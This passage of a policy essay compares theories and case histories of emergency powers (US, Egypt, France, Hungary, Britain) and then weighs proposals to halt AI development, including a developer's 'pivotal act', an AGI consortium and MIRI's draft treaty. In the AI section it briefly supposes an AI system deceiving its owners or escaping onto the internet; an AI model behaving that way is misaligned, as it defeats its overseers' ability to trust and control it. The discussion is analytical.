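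Levinson and Balkin describe the American version of this pattern. A president announces a crisis and asks Congress for new powers, which Congress grants by statute and usually does not repeal. The powers are thus "banked away for future use", sometimes in a very different kind of crisis. In Rome the person who used the power did not declare the emergency, whereas an American president generally does both.

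Separating the two roles helps only if their holders are independent in practice. Friedrich had already noticed that a cabinet which leads the parliamentary majority in effect appoints itself. Ackerman's higher thresholds are one way to address this, because a governing party rarely has 70 per cent of the seats.

Levinson and Balkin also point out that modern emergency power often has no single holder. In what they call "distributed dictatorships", separate agencies each have wide discretion that nobody can practically review. Their examples are the Federal Reserve's response to the financial crisis and the power of the Centers for Disease Control to impose quarantines. Dividing power this way makes a coup less likely, since the head of a public health agency does not command the army. But it also makes it harder for the public to check that the power has been given back, because no one person's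 resignation would show it.

The European Union, which has no comprehensive set of emergency rules, now faces the same choice. Arribas (2024), in *Regulating European emergency powers*, argues that this gap has encouraged "creative institutional practices", and prefers the constitutional model to the legislative one. Katz and McCubbins (2018), in *Constitutions of Exception*, are much more critical of constitutional clauses, arguing that provisions for suspending a constitution threaten democratic stability. They note that suspensions often interrupt scheduled elections and typically bring the military into civilian government. Bracher reached a similar conclusion about Weimar. A drafter therefore has to weigh the risk that governments will be tempted to invoke a constitutional clause against the risk that emergency statutes will become permanent.

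### Breaking the law openly

Other writers would change neither the constitution nor the statutes. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* divides theorists of crisis into legalists, who want every response to be lawful, and extralegalists, who think a serious crisis calls for action outside the law. Oren Gross gave the fullest modern statement of the extralegal position.

The argument goes back to *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the Supreme Court upheld a wartime military order that excluded everyone of Japanese ancestry from a designated area. In a dissent that Tribe and Gudridge quote, Justice Robert Jackson warned that the principle behind such a ruling "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any later official who claims an urgent need. He thought a military order might do less lasting harm than a judgment that held it constitutional.

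Gross (2003) proposed a procedure to address this worry. An official who believes that only an illegal act can prevent a catastrophe may commit it, but must openly admit breaking the law. The public then decides whether to approve. For instance, a legislature can pass an act of indemnity, or a jury can refuse to convict. If the public does not approve, the official faces the ordinary legal consequences. The law stays unchanged, so later officials gain no new power, and the risk of punishment should deter anyone unsure that the act is necessary.

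Locke's executive also acts against the law for the public good, but already has the authority to do so, whereas Gross's official has none until the public grants it. In the terms of Schmitt's 1921 book, this official acts without a commission and asks for one afterwards. Rousseau came close to the idea when he approved of the Romans both honouring and punishing Cicero.

Ackerman replies that officials who have come to treat lawbreaking as a virtue may stir up further panic and establish permanent arbitrary rule. He also argues that approval after the fact is not a sufficient check, and wants the legislature to review and reauthorise the powers while officials are still using them. Robespierre's use of Cicero to defend illegal arrests supports Ackerman's argument.

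The requirement of openness is also easy to evade, because officials who expect prison have every reason to keep quiet. Officials who expect public approval have little to fear from confessing, so the procedure works best on those who are unsure how the public will react but are honest enough to confess anyway.

### Whether legality can govern an emergency

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus thinks this choice between bending the law and breaking it is a false one. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he argues that legality involves more than rules written in advance. Officials must also be able to show a legal basis for what they do, give reasons for it and justify it to someone independent. Legislators cannot foresee every emergency, but they can set up institutions that enforce these requirements during one. His example is a British commission that heard appeals against deportation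 on grounds of national security, where advocates with security clearance could challenge secret evidence on the appellant's behalf.

Germany's post-war constitution gives some support to the idea that legal limits can be written for extreme cases. Ackerman notes that its provisions for armed attack allow detention for up to four days without a judicial hearing, and forbid anyone to impair the work of the Constitutional Court or its judges. The government gains power under these rules but still has to answer to a court.

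Dyzenhaus is especially critical of what he calls grey holes, in which a detainee gets some kind of hearing, but one so weak that the government can do as it likes. He considers them worse than legal black holes, in which a detainee has no rights at all, because the hearing makes arbitrary power look lawful. He and Gross both fear a legal system that provides cover for abuse, but they draw opposite conclusions from it.

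The main weakness of Dyzenhaus's position is the record of the courts. Ackerman describes a cycle in which judges permit harsh measures during a crisis and regret it when calm returns. After *Korematsu*, for example, no president symbolically rescinded the internment order until 1976, and Congress did not compensate the people who had been interned until 1988. Cole, who defends the courts against Ackerman, quotes Rossiter's view that any relief from American courts in wartime would be "precious little and far too late". Dyzenhaus can reply that the judges in such cases failed in a duty that still binds them. This reply defends the principle, but the principle protects people in detention only if judges act on it.

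### Politics as the restraint

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that the law could do what Dyzenhaus asks of it. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they argue that legislatures and courts lack the speed and information to control a modern president in a crisis, and therefore give way. But they think politics still restrains a president from tyranny, because a president has to win elections, keep a party together and persuade the public. A president who needs to be trusted may even accept limits voluntarily, for instance by appointing members of the other party or agreeing to an independent inquiry.

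This claim is partly persuasive. *The political constitution of emergency powers* (2008) argues more narrowly that, under some conditions, political controls restrain emergency powers more effectively than legal ones, and sometimes more quickly. For example, a court may take two years to rule on a measure that a hostile party conference could defeat in a weekend.

However, politics protects some people much better than others. The detainees Cole describes were foreign nationals, nearly all from predominantly Arab countries. They could not vote, and many voters probably found their detention reassuring, so a president who depended entirely on public opinion would have had little reason to release them.

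Political restraint also relies on law more than Posner and Vermeule suggest. Voters can punish a president only if the election takes place on time, officials count the votes honestly and newspapers can report what the government has done. The German election of March 1933, for example, did little to restrain a government that had already silenced many of its opponents.

Ackerman rejects the choice between law and politics. He gives priority to what he calls checks and balances, because a president can always find lawyers to stretch a written definition of "emergency" and the public will struggle to follow the dispute. A definition becomes useful when the president has to return to a body that can refuse to extend the powers. The escalator is a legal rule, but it is meant to work through the politicians who vote under it and can restrain the president.

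### Normal and exceptional government

Lazar objects to dividing political life into a normal condition governed by law and an exceptional one governed by someone's will. *The Rule of Law and the Roman Dictatorship* calls this division a blunt tool. Even in quiet times, states are under the rule of law only to a degree. Zicchittu (2026) similarly observes that classical constitutional theory treated a crisis as a rupture and neglected how crises unfold inside a constitution.

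Lazar's 2009 book, *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies*, extends this argument to ethics. Governments care about order and security as well as rights even in ordinary times, so they do not need a special emergency morality to justify emergency measures. Rights also still matter when a government overrides them. An official who detains someone in an epidemic may have good reason to do so and still owe that person an explanation, decent treatment and perhaps compensation.

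Her approach makes it easier to see power that a formal test would miss. Someone using it to judge an emergency would ask which officials can still refuse to cooperate, who controls the money and what happens to the least protected people. The answers could be worrying even when no emergency has been declared, as with the statutes that Levinson and Balkin describe.

But a clear line between normal and emergency government is also useful. The escalator needs a starting date from which to count the months, and citizens who know that an emergency is in force can ask when it will end. If the difference is only one of degree, a government can expand its power gradually and deny at every stage that anything exceptional has begun. Lazar may well be right that the line is artificial, but an artificial line can still be enforced, as a speed limit is.

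### Common ground and remaining disputes

None of these writers would let the holder of emergency power alone decide whether that power is justified, and none thinks a written limit is enough without someone to enforce it. They disagree over who should be able to refuse the holder, and when. Ackerman relies on a minority of legislators every two months, and Dyzenhaus on independent tribunals in each case. Gross leaves the judgment to the public after the event, while Posner and Vermeule think voters and parties exert pressure throughout. These checks can be combined, except that a government can hardly promise to keep every measure lawful while planning to break the law openly.

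All of them also assume that the existing order survives, because they need a legislature to vote, a court to hear the case, or an electorate to give its verdict. Ackerman is explicit about this. His whole scheme depends on the claim that terrorists cannot destroy an established democracy, and he concedes that when a real threat to the state's existence arises, giving the executive a free hand "may well be a plausible response". The theories are therefore designed for commissarial dictatorship and offer much less help with a sovereign dictator, who has removed the institutions that were supposed to restrain the executive.

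## How modern emergency powers have ended or failed to end, 1976 to 2026

When Ackerman proposed his escalator in 2004, a simpler rule for ending emergencies had been US law since 1976. In the early 1970s a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still legally in force. The oldest was Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, and the others dated from the Korean War, a postal strike in 1970 and a currency crisis in 1971. The National Emergencies Act, which President Gerald Ford signed on 14 September 1976, ended the powers based on all four and set a procedure for later emergencies.

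### Yearly renewal in the United States

A president who declares an emergency under the National Emergencies Act must publish the declaration, send it to Congress and name the statutes whose powers he intends to use. The emergency ends after one year unless he publishes a notice continuing it, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). Every six months, each house of Congress is supposed to meet and consider a vote on ending it.

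The Act grants no emergency powers. Those come from a "buffet of other laws", as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts it. Presidents have mostly used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets them freeze property and block transactions in response to a foreign threat.

At first, simple majorities in both houses could end an emergency without the president's agreement, through a device called a legislative veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot change anyone's legal position by a vote that the president has no chance to reject. Congress amended the Act two years later, and it now has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so the president can keep an emergency going with the support of 34 of the 100 senators. Under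 Ackerman's escalator, by contrast, 88 opponents in a chamber of 435 would eventually be enough to end an emergency.

Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* gives the history of 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Sorting them by what happened to each gives these totals:

| Status on 24 June 2026 | Emergencies |
|---|---|
| Clearly in force | 47 |
| Ended by a president | 32 |
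| Ended by Congress | 1 |
| Recorded as expired | 1 |
| No renewal or ending on record | 10 |

The Preamble counted 48 emergencies in force in March 2026. Small differences between counts are unavoidable, because presidents have left the status of some emergencies unclear. For example, nobody appears to have ended or renewed the swine flu emergency of 2009, though by law it should have lapsed after a year.

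The oldest US national emergency still in force began on 14 November 1979, after Iranian revolutionaries took American embassy staff hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but on 3 November 2026 President Donald Trump extended the emergency into its forty-eighth year. *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), his notice in the Federal Register, gives as the reason that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized". That is true, but it makes the end of the emergency depend on normal relations, which may never come, rather than on the end of the hostage crisis.

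Congress has ended one emergency in fifty years. On 10 April 2023 a joint resolution terminated the Covid-19 emergency of March 2020. President Joe Biden opposed the resolution but signed it. His administration had already planned to end the emergency on 11 May, so Congress ended it about a month early. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Donald Trump's emergency at the southern border, but he vetoed the resolution.

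The six-monthly reviews have done even less to end emergencies. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* cites earlier reports that found no evidence that Congress had carried out the reviews properly. Congress should have held more than ninety for the Iran emergency alone.

The yearly deadline has not forced presidents to think hard about renewal either. In 2014 Barack Obama ended the substantive provisions of an emergency protecting Iraqi property but left the emergency itself in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026. A second Iran emergency, dating from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, though the Brennan Center still lists it as one continuous emergency. The one emergency it records as having expired, which concerned Russian uranium, ended in 2013 only after Obama had declared a new one with the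 same practical effect.

An end date on an ordinary statute can even lead a president to declare an emergency. The American law on export controls had a sunset clause, and when Congress let the law lapse, presidents declared national emergencies to keep the same controls in force. They did this six times between 1983 and 2001, and the last of these emergencies was still in force in 2026.

However, these are mostly narrow powers, and an emergency over Belarus doesn't take away any American's right to a trial. Sanctions often need to last for years, and the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* puts the usual length of an emergency under that law at nearly a decade. Congress may have left many of these emergencies in place because it agreed with them. The American record is therefore poor evidence about dictatorship, but it covers enough cases to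 be good evidence about yearly renewal. If the person who holds a power can renew it by signing a notice, the power usually continues until that person or a successor wants to give it up.

### Egypt, 1981 to 2021

In Egypt, parliament had to approve each extension, and for almost thirty years it always did. Islamist soldiers murdered President Anwar Sadat on 6 October 1981, and the government declared an emergency under a 1958 law. The police could then hold people without charge, and the president could send civilians to special courts that allowed no appeal. Sadat's successor, Hosni Mubarak, kept the emergency in force throughout his rule. His party controlled parliament, which extended the emergency for two or three years at a time.

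In 2010 Egypt's government promised to use its emergency powers only against terrorism and drug trafficking. The protesters who brought down Mubarak in February 2011 demanded, among other things, an end to emergency rule. The generals who replaced him kept the state of emergency until its last extension ran out on 31 May 2012.

Egypt's constitution of 2014 set a much stricter limit. An emergency could last three months, and parliament could extend it once, for another three, by a two-thirds vote. In April 2017, after bombings at two churches, President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi declared an emergency that continued in practice until October 2021. Every six months, the government let the emergency lapse for a day or more and then declared a new one. The constitution had nothing like Ackerman's rule against this, and parliament, which was full of Sisi's supporters, did not want to add one.

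### France, 2015 to 2021

France had an independent parliament and courts, and its emergency did end. On 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. That night the government declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law passed during the Algerian War. The law let the police search homes and the interior minister confine people to a particular town, both without a judge's prior approval. The government could declare the emergency for only twelve days, and each extension needed an act of parliament.

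France's parliament extended the state of emergency six times. The first vote in the National Assembly was 551 to 6, which would have met every threshold in Ackerman's escalator. On 14 July 2016 President François Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament voted to extend the emergency for another six months.

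The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after Hollande's successor, Emmanuel Macron, signed a law that put versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Officials could set up security zones, close places of worship and restrict a suspect's movements. They could also search homes, though now only with a judge's permission. Parliament set these four powers to expire at the end of 2020, but extended them to July 2021, when it made them permanent.

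People can reasonably disagree about whether this was a success. The government gave up its exceptional status, and judges regained control over searches. But someone the interior minister confined to one town in 2016 could face a milder form of the same restriction in 2022, when no emergency was in force and the power had no end date. Ferejohn and Pasquino's two models, the constitutional emergency and the ordinary statute, can therefore occur in sequence, with the emergency serving as a trial period for the statute.

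### Hungary, 2016 to 2026

Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, declared an emergency over the pandemic in March 2020. Parliament, where his party Fidesz held two-thirds of the seats, soon let him rule by decree without an end date. The government ended this emergency in June and declared another in November.

By the spring of 2022 the pandemic was a weak reason for continuing the state of emergency. On 24 May Orbán announced a new one because of the war in Ukraine, and on the same day parliament amended the constitution to allow an emergency over a war in a neighbouring country. The opposition objected that the government wanted to avoid consulting parliament on important matters, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Magyar cancels state of emergency in Hungary* (2026). Over the next four years, the government issued more than 170 decrees under the war emergency. Topky's *Stav núdze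 sa v Maďarsku skončil, časť opatrení zakotvili do legislatívy* reports that the Hungarian news site Telex judged some of them almost impossible to justify by the fighting in Ukraine.

This emergency ended on 14 May 2026 because Orbán, after sixteen years in power, lost the 12 April election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. Magyar wrote, "We are returning to normality" (quoted in Erkul Dayanc, 2026, *Hungary ends state of emergency imposed during pandemic, Ukraine war*).

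Tisza had criticised rule by decree, but after the election Magyar asked the outgoing government to extend the emergency to 31 May to give him time to change the relevant laws. Instead, the new parliament passed a law on 9 May that made some of the emergency measures permanent. They included price caps on fuel, limits on the profit margins for certain goods, and delayed loan repayments for farmers hit by frost, drought or swine fever. A permanent cap on petrol prices is less worrying than a permanent power to search homes. But Magyar's request shows that even an opponent of an emergency may want to extend it briefly, because after six years people had come to depend on decrees that would lapse on the day it ended.

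Hungary also had a separate emergency, a "state of crisis caused by mass migration", dating from 2016. Magyar ended the emergency that had let his rival rule by decree, but his government extended this one to 31 December 2026. It mainly burdens foreigners, who do not vote in Hungarian parliamentary elections. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) objects that the conditions that could justify it no longer exist.

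### A pandemic statute that expired on time

The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in less than a week in March 2020. Among other things, the Act postponed local elections by a year and let the police detain people who might be infectious. Its temporary provisions were to expire after two years, and the House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep them. It voted 330 to 24 to keep them in September 2020, and 76 members opposed renewal the following March. Ministers dropped some of the powers early. Most of the rest expired on schedule in March 2022, though a few provisions continued for up to six more months and some had been permanent from the start.

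The Act shows that a sunset clause can work, but this was an easy case. By 2022 most people had been vaccinated, and the governing party was tired of restrictions too. Some of the powers had also proved useless. Prosecutors reviewed the first charges brought under the power to detain infectious people and found that all of them were mistakes.

Ministers used a 1984 public health law, not the Coronavirus Act, to make the rules that kept people in England at home. Each set of lockdown rules had a time limit, and none remain in force. But the 1984 law has no expiry date, so a minister could use it to issue new rules at any time.

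### Four ways a temporary power lasts

Each of these countries had a date or condition for ending the emergency, but the emergency powers outlasted it in four main ways.

| How the power lasts | Clearest case | Why the end date fails |
|---|---|---|
| Routine renewal | The US emergency over Iran, since 1979 | Renewal takes one notice a year |
| Redefinition of the threat | Hungary, from pandemic to war in 2022 | A new reason starts a new emergency |
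| Transfer into ordinary law | France, 2017 to 2021 | The emergency ends but its powers do not |
| Loss of the body that could end it | Hitler's Enabling Act, 1933 to 1945 | The vote takes place, but nobody is free to refuse |

Governments can routinely renew emergency powers without bad intentions. In September 2026, Trump renewed the emergency declared over the attacks of 11 September 2001, as every president since George W. Bush had done. A companion order, also from September 2001, lets the government label people and groups as global terrorists and freeze their assets. Julie Myers Wood, a senior Treasury official in the years after the attacks, recalls that nobody decided to make this system permanent. It "became permanent anyway," she wrote in a passage quoted by Truthout, because officials found it unthinkable to let the authority lapse and awkward to reopen the question.

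Wood also complains that presidents now use these powers against Venezuela and fentanyl, which nobody had in mind in 2001. A president can extend an emergency to new threats without a new declaration, and this is easy when the original threat is described broadly, for example as "terrorism". Obama declared an emergency over malicious hacking in 2015, and Biden drew on it in 2023 for part of his executive order on artificial intelligence. That is one reason such statutes come up as a possible basis for halting AI development.

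Transfer into ordinary law is the most defensible of the four, because parliament can debate the power and narrow it once the panic has passed, as the French parliament did with searches. It is also the hardest to undo, because a government that repeals the power risks being blamed for the next attack.

The most dangerous failure is the loss of a body able to end the emergency, because it makes every other safeguard ineffective. This can happen in less extreme cases than the Nazi-controlled Reichstag. Mubarak's parliament met and voted, but it had no members likely to refuse him. The US Congress lost its power to end emergencies by simple majority through a court ruling on a case unrelated to emergencies. It could still object, but with much less effect.

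Most of these cases fit neither of Schmitt's categories well. The holders of emergency powers said they were protecting the existing order and did not announce a new one, but they did not restore the earlier condition either. The emergency became part of the normal order. In Egypt, after thirty years of emergency rule, few young people could have remembered anything else.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

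Individual cases cannot show whether emergencies damage democracy in general, because writers tend to choose the alarming ones. Lührmann and Rooney (2019) ran the first statistical test in *When Democracy has a Fever*, using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. They found that democracies were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

The 59 per cent is a relative increase. If 5 in 100 democracies would otherwise decline in a given year, about 8 in 100 would decline during an emergency, so most would still come through it intact.

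The problem is that governments choose when to declare an emergency. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts has more reason to declare one, and a country in the middle of a coup or an insurgency may be losing its democracy whatever the government declares. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge part of this in their title. They compare emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of a serious illness and can also make it worse.

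President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey declared an emergency in July 2016, five days after part of the army had tried to overthrow him. It lasted two years, during which the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. In April 2017, with the emergency still in force, voters narrowly approved a new constitutional system that abolished the office of prime minister and gave its powers to the president. This is close to the step from commissarial to sovereign dictatorship, since Erdoğan used an emergency meant to protect the constitution to replace much of it. But he had been putting pressure on judges and journalists for years before the coup attempt, and he might have obtained the same constitution without an emergency, though probably with more difficulty.

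Part of the measured decline may also be the emergency itself, because researchers usually score democracies partly on rights such as free assembly, and an emergency suspends some of those rights by definition. That part matters much less if the rights come back afterwards.

Other errors could make the effect look too small. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's government under Narendra Modi used a long series of presidential orders that together amounted to undeclared rule by decree. A study that counts only declared emergencies would place such a country in the group without one, which would shrink the measured difference between the groups.

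The 59 per cent figure is therefore best treated as a reason to watch a democracy more closely during a state of emergency, whether or not the emergency causes any decline. It is little help to a drafter deciding which rules to adopt, because it does not distinguish between emergencies. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, asks the more useful question of how, and under which conditions, declared emergencies lead to democratic decline. Rooney (2019), in *Emergency powers in democratic states*, assembled some of the material needed to answer it, a dataset of the formal emergency rules of every democracy from 1800 to 2012.

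Bjørnskov and Voigt have gone furthest in testing the design of emergency constitutions. One of their studies looks at natural disasters, which governments can't choose to have, so it partly avoids the problem of governments choosing their own emergencies. After allowing for the severity of the disaster, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more additional power in an emergency. They also found that basic rights suffered more after a disaster in countries where an emergency was easier to declare.

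The result about deaths is surprising, since the usual argument for strong emergency powers is that they save lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Another possible explanation is that countries with powerful executives have worse buildings or slower ambulances, which a statistical control may miss. The study therefore doesn't prove that emergency powers cause deaths, but it weakens the assumption that a government with more power will handle a flood better.

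Their research on the pandemic found that unlawful emergencies were more common in democracies, but this finding has a similar problem. A dictator whose laws already allow everything has little need to break them, so obeying the law is a useful measure only where the law limits what a government can do.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Expiry dates that the holder of emergency powers can extend alone have the weakest record of ending those powers. The US emergencies are the largest set of cases, and the yearly deadline has rarely ended one. The deadline does produce a public notice each year, which is how the public knows that the Iran emergency is still in force.

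A vote in parliament works better, but only if some members are willing to refuse. Egypt, France and Britain all required such votes, and the results depended more on how independent the parliament was than on how the law was worded. Even independent parliaments seldom refuse soon after an attack. The French and British votes were still useful because ministers had to defend the powers in public and sometimes gave up those they could not defend.

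A limit on how long an emergency can last needs a rule against declaring another when it expires, as Egypt showed after 2017. The list of permitted grounds also needs protection against quick changes, since Hungary's parliament was able to add a ground on the day Orbán wanted it.

Elections held on time have a better record of ending emergency powers than most safeguards designed for emergencies. Hungarian voters removed a government that had ruled by decree for most of six years. Biden ended Trump's emergencies over the southern border and the International Criminal Court within months of taking office in 2021. A change of government can also restart an emergency, as when Trump declared both again in 2025. Still, there is a reasonable case for forbidding any government to postpone a national election under its own emergency powers.

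There is almost no evidence for the supermajority escalator. The pandemic might have tested South Africa's simple version, but the government never declared a constitutional state of emergency. It declared a "national state of disaster" under an ordinary 2002 statute that let a minister extend it by a month at a time without a vote in parliament. The minister kept extending it until April 2022, more than two years after the declaration.

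## Proposals to halt AI development and the authority behind them, 2022 to 2026

Most people who want to halt AI development fear that companies will build a superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at every mental task, before anyone knows how to make it do what people want. Researchers call this problem alignment. If several companies or states could each build a system that kills everyone, a halt has to bind even those who disagree with it. Different proposals since 2022 would give a single AI developer, a group of states or the US president the power to impose one.

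### A pivotal act by one developer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in June 2022 that human survival would require a pivotal act. This is a single action, usually imagined as using advanced AI, that prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. His example was to burn all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI systems.

Yudkowsky expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If the leader held back, that would only delay the danger, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. Building a weak, safe system would not help either, since a careless competitor could still build a lethal one six months later. He concluded that the first developer with a powerful system it can control has to use it to stop everyone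 else. He denied that a milder act would be enough, because he thought a system too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop the rest of the world.

He gave burning the chips as an example and did not recommend it. He thought every pivotal act he knew of was politically unmentionable, so he chose an example that he could disown and that slightly overestimated the power required. He also wrote that he would accept a system that carried out such a task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, since he expected everyone to die otherwise.

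Nobody grants a developer this power. It decides for itself that there is an emergency, what to destroy and when to stop.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, had answered this kind of argument two months earlier in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He had heard it from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom meant it seriously. He accepts that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and that some project will probably build an unsafe system if the world lets every project continue. But he denies that the first successful developer should therefore shut down the others by force.

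He thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company that intends to sabotage its rivals has to hire people who are willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. Other institutions stop cooperating with it, and its staff distrust each other. Rivals who hear of the plan, perhaps from former employees, have more reason to race and take risks. When the company finally has a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use it before anyone can intervene. The system might also be deceiving its owners, which makes it a bad choice for an attack on other people's property.

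Critch expects a company to develop other surprising capabilities before it can build a system fit for a pivotal act. The company could show these to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology. He wants humanity to be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, for instance if a system escaped onto the internet, and objects only to AI developers planning and building the means to do so. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, his follow-up that June, proposed reaching the same safety through many acts by many people and institutions. He admitted that this takes more coordination, but thought it would involve less extreme risks.

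One of Critch's readers objected that people consider pivotal acts because most organisations are not worried about AI, so it is useless to give the job to the United Nations without a way to persuade it. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the reader wrote. Another disliked Critch's phrase "legitimate global regulatory efforts", because officials can call something illegitimate without showing that it does any harm. Critch agreed and wrote instead of "a broader base of consensual actors". The new wording is clearer, but it doesn't explain what gives the consenting parties authority over a developer who refuses.

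Critch and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether governments would act on evidence in time. Critch's warnings about racing and distrust hold even if governments are slow, but if governments never act, his process produces no halt.

### A consortium and a cap on computation

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), addressed to the governments preparing for Britain's AI Safety Summit that year, proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). MAGIC would run the world's only project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds humans in all areas. Everyone else would face a cap on training, the process that gives an AI system its abilities.

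They set the cap at 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations computers perform during training. They estimated that this was around the size of ChatGPT. Somewhat smaller projects would need approval from MAGIC or a regulator it had certified. MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch" for quickly halting training and withdrawing AI products in an emergency, and regulators would practise using it in drills.

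The consortium could develop more powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that it was safe. The researchers judging the evidence would therefore work for the only organisation allowed to go ahead, and might find it hard to be impartial about whether to continue their own project.

A draft treaty from the same year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would enter into force sixty days after a second state ratified it, so it could at first bind only two countries. Either could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests in danger.

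### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a much more detailed plan in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, each with a commentary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue for it in a shorter conference paper with the same title.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and all its positive decisions would require both to agree. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a director-general, whom the Council would appoint for four years and could recall. In an urgent case, the director-general could change the limits on training immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

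| Computation used in training | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the technical body may monitor the training |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited, unless the technical body makes an exception |
| More than 10²³, for further training of an existing system | Prohibited |

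By mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 systems with more than 10²⁴ operations each. Under a halt on training at that scale, people could keep using these systems, but nobody could train another.

Inspectors can't easily see what software a company is writing, so the draft controls hardware. States would have 120 days to move every large cluster of AI chips into facilities open to inspection. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would also have to ban research into much more efficient training methods. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers and track where they work.

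Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a cap on computation would fail without such restrictions. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer have to report it. Regulators would have to lower the limits every year, until they were monitoring home computers. If some research continued despite the ban, enforcing the halt would therefore require more intrusive powers the longer it lasted.

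#### Force against those who refuse

The draft agreement authorises "Protective Actions" against anyone who seems to be building superintelligence, including states that never signed. A signatory needs "credible evidence" and should normally try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council first. As a last resort, it may sabotage computer systems, seize chips or bomb a data centre. Unauthorised training above the limits automatically counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the attacker need not prove what the developer intended.

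Several rules limit this power. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and may not be a pretext for regime change or taking territory. The attacking state must publicly announce its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, when the other side verifiably gives up its chips, or when the attacking state itself decides that the threat is over. The Executive Council then reviews whether the action was justified.

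That review would be weak in the cases that matter most, because the Council acts by consensus. The United States could block a finding against an American strike, and China could block a finding against a Chinese one. Short-notice inspections of suspicious sites also need consensus, so either country could veto an inspection on its own soil. Under the draft, each country would use its own intelligence services to watch the other, which partly makes up for this.

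Other countries would have much less protection. They could suggest amendments, but any amendment the Council agreed to would take effect for everyone. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects who has power over AI, and they expect the Council to admit other important states. They are probably right that neither superpower would accept being outvoted. But a small country that suspected both superpowers of breaking the rules would have no recourse within the agreement.

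#### How the agreement would end

The agreement has unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years. A state could withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests in danger. During that year it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it would still be subject to Protective Actions, so withdrawal would not free it from the halt.

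The withdrawal article sets no condition for ending the halt itself. Scher and colleagues offer some possible conditions, while leaving the details open:

- alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years
- experts agree that methods for aligning a superintelligence work
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems
- an internationally monitored project is ready to develop AI with due caution

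World leaders might add others, such as a solution to mass unemployment. Scher and colleagues think the halt could last for decades, because alignment is probably hard and it is difficult to be sure that a solution works. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last longer if five years is not enough.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studies the neglected question of how a halt should end. He examines treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the ozone layer and the climate, and finds that none sets out specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly regulate early withdrawal by a single state.

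Each way of ending an agreement to halt AI development has drawbacks. A fixed term has a clear end, but companies may spend the last year preparing to race, and AI may still be unsafe when the term expires. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments may disagree with it and resent the loss of control. Companies with money at stake would try to satisfy any written condition whether or not the risk had fallen, and people who oppose AI might try to prolong the halt after it had become unnecessary.

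Finke recommends an agreement that runs for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. He suggests four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a large data centre has taken so far, so that members could keep ahead of a rival outside the agreement. MIRI's draft requires twelve months because MIRI is mainly worried about the state that withdraws.

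Finke's plan postpones the hardest decision, which seems reasonable because nobody can yet write down a reliable test for safe superintelligence. It also gives the decision to people who would not be building the systems. Its weakness is that the new organisation could fail to agree on any conditions before the fixed period ends.

#### The objection from authoritarianism

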